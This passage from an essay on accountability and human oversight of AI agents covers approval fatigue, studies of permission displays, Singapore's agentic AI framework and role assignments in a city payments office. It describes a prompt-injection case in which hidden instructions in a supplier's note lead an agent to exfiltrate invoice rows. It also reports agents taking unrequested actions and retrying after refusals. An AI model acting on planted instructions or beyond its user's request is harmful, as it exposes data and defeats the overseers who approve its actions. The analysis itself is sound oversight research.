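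The same authority published an evaluation of the regime in 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed thought people's behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence, since firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and opinions cannot show what would have happened without the regime. The regime also suits people with more protection than most owners of AI agents would have. A refunds manager might take on a similar risk to a bank executive without the high pay or the means to hire a lawyer.

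### Do people behave better when a system names them?

Psychologists expect people to take more care if they may have to justify themselves. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013) studied this using written scenarios in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*. They found that people were less inclined to break access rules when a system made them identifiable, logged and audited their actions, or made them aware of other users.

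*Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (2015) tested similar features on mock login screens. The participants were 318 employees of a large private university who could open the academic records of about 1.5 million people. Each read a story about someone breaking the access rules, saw four login screens, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to do the same. They also rated how accountable they would feel. Each screen had a random combination of four features, and the table gives the average effect of each feature.

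| Feature on the screen | Increase in felt accountability (scale from 3 to 21) | Implied fall in intention to break the rule (scale from 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own photo, name and job | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Signs that someone would evaluate their conduct | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| Signs of monitoring | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| Signs that colleagues were online | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Vance and colleagues found that intention fell by 0.187 points for each extra point of felt accountability, so the last column multiplies each increase by 0.187. At the average increases, all four features together would lower intention through felt accountability by about 0.6 points out of 10, a modest effect. Vance and colleagues call the effect very large because they multiply 0.187 by the widest possible change in felt accountability.

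The employees were also rating stories, and their stated intentions may differ from what they would do. Everyone already had an individual account, so the experiment tested reminders of being identifiable rather than a switch from shared to individual accounts. Still, signs of monitoring and evaluation had more effect than a name and photo, which fits Bovens's view that accountability requires someone who will ask questions.

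An AI agent has no reputation to protect, so any such effect would have to work through people. For example, the refunds manager might see an on-screen reminder that the agent is acting under the manager's authority and that the auditor will review a sample of its payments.

### How much human approval catches

Organisations often rely on an approver to catch an agent's mistakes. NIST calls the habit of approving frequent requests without checking them "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack in which criminals with a stolen password send login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

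Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

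Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Even so, the result suggests that simply adding a second approver is not enough. Two people who each independently caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would together catch only about 25 per cent.

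The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. One explanation is that people engage more with a question about what they want than with a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, supports this. It found that user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

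People also approve actions that they understand but never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant during a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3 per cent of the time.

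Another group first set a rule for each kind of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully random. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, an approver in the payments office might similarly grant an agent authority that the caseworker never meant to give it.

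Better information helps people judge an agent's requests for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, using one of four displays.

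| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from providing more facts. The benefit of linking them is uncertain. After adjustment, results were 7.9 percentage points better when the display linked the facts than when it didn't, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on connections across several steps, approvers accepted 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

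A clearer display may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped participants find errors faster and raised their confidence but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a programming agent. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones while remaining confident. A forged account number is a silent defect because the payment goes through normally.

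Workload matters as well as design. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time pressure, fatigue and too much information made them give up on reviewing requests. One described refusing several requests, then watching the agent try another approach and being unsure whether it still respected the limit. None of these studies observed a payments office, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. The studies cannot give the error rate for a particular approver, but they make it unreasonable to assume that someone who clicked "approve" had checked the request.

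### Singapore's framework

In January 2026 Singapore launched what its digital ministry, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls the first comprehensive guide in the world for companies that deploy AI agents. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, holds that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what agents do, and it suggests dividing the work among four groups:

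- Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the overall approach to risk.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agents.
- Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses.
- Users follow the rules, attend training and report problems.

For companies that use outside vendors, IMDA recommends separate identities for agents, logs of the tools they use, and contracts that divide obligations clearly. A company that cannot get these should consider giving the agent less to do. This advice would have helped the city, which let a vendor's sub-agent supply bank details but had no way to see where they came from.

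IMDA wants every agent's identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A department may contain dozens of people, and a supervising agent cannot answer to a council, so an office could follow the advice and still have no named owner. One example in IMDA's framework does better. The accounting firm PwC Singapore gives its report-writing system a "use case owner", who remains accountable for using it responsibly and for making sure that people oversee it.

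IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had the full log than when they had only a description or the details of the action. A short request would have to keep the facts that matter, such as where an account number came from. IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers reject actions, since a low rate may mean that they are not really checking, though it may equally mean that the agent is usually right. An office could find out which by inserting harmless test items, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the approver catches.

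The framework has no penalties. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes it as a best-practice guide. A company can therefore give people all the recommended duties without setting up a body that could question the people who hold them.

### The payments office with named roles

The payments office could assign the six roles like this:

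| Role | Holder | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the refunds agent | Manager of the refunds team | Can pause the agent and cut off the vendor; has a named deputy |
| Issuer | Engineer | Replaces svc-pay with three accounts; the refunds agent can pay only bank accounts already on file |
| Person who sets the task | Caseworker | Selects the refunds and a spending limit on a form |
| Approver | The present approver | Reviews each change of bank details separately, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
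| Independent recorder | City's records office | Receives entries directly from the payments and approval systems |
| Forum | Council's audit committee | Can question the head of the office and, through the contract, the vendor |

The invoices agent and the nightly script also need owners. The head of the office answers for the whole arrangement and has something like second-order responsibility for any role left empty. Thompson would add an overseer from outside the office to review the design.

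Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses something like the caseworker's form for its payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. Similar limits would make the caseworker's request much less vague, though they could not detect a forged email.

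If the forger tried again, the sub-agent might still take the false account number from the email and return it. But the refunds agent could not change supplier 3317's record. It would have to send the change to the approver, who would phone the supplier and learn that it had not moved banks.

If the approver skipped the call, they would have to explain why. If the approver had reported having no time for calls and the head had done nothing, the head would have more to explain. If the refunds agent could change the record after all, the engineer would have to answer first. If someone at the supplier was working with the forger and confirmed the change by phone, perhaps nobody in the office would deserve blame, but the refunds manager would still have to explain the loss to the committee.

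The new checks need not take longer than carefully reviewing every item. At their median speed, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who had linked evidence would take about 77 minutes to review a batch of 140 items, and they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. If five of the 140 items involved a change of bank and each phone call took ten minutes, the calls would take 50 minutes and use information that the forger does not control.

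The arrangement has other drawbacks. Some payments will be late because the supplier does not answer the phone. The engineer has to maintain three accounts instead of one, the records office needs staff who understand the log, and somebody has to update the register whenever a manager goes on leave. A very small office may not have enough people to keep the roles apart and might have to borrow an approver from another department.

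### When a named owner becomes a scapegoat

Naming an owner makes it easier to find out what went wrong, but it also makes it easier to end the inquiry too soon. After a fraud, the head could point to the register and dismiss the refunds manager without changing the vendor or the approver's workload. An owner with a title but little control would be another moral crumple zone, and the office would have created this one on purpose.

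The risk is greatest when somebody inherits an agent. A new manager may have to answer for a payment the day after becoming the agent's owner, without knowing that it uses an outside vendor. A written handover should list the agent's permissions, vendors and known problems, and the new owner should be able to pause the agent until they have read the handover.

The owner also needs a way to put warnings on record. If the refunds manager asks for a limit on batch sizes and the head refuses, the records office should keep the request and the refusal where neither person can delete them. The audit committee could then apply a test like the one for British senior managers and ask what the owner could reasonably have done with the power, time and budget they had.

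These protections can encourage defensive behaviour. An owner might warn the head about every conceivable problem, so that one warning is bound to match whatever goes wrong. Harsh managers can make matters worse. Vance and colleagues cite research by Breaux and others in which greater accountability harmed employees with abusive supervisors. The committee can discourage empty warnings by asking what the owner did with the powers they already had. An owner who predicted a fraud in writing but never used the pause button would still have to explain why.

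Some managers will decline to own an agent on these terms, and the office should let them. If nobody with enough authority and knowledge is willing to answer for the refunds agent, the head should not run it.
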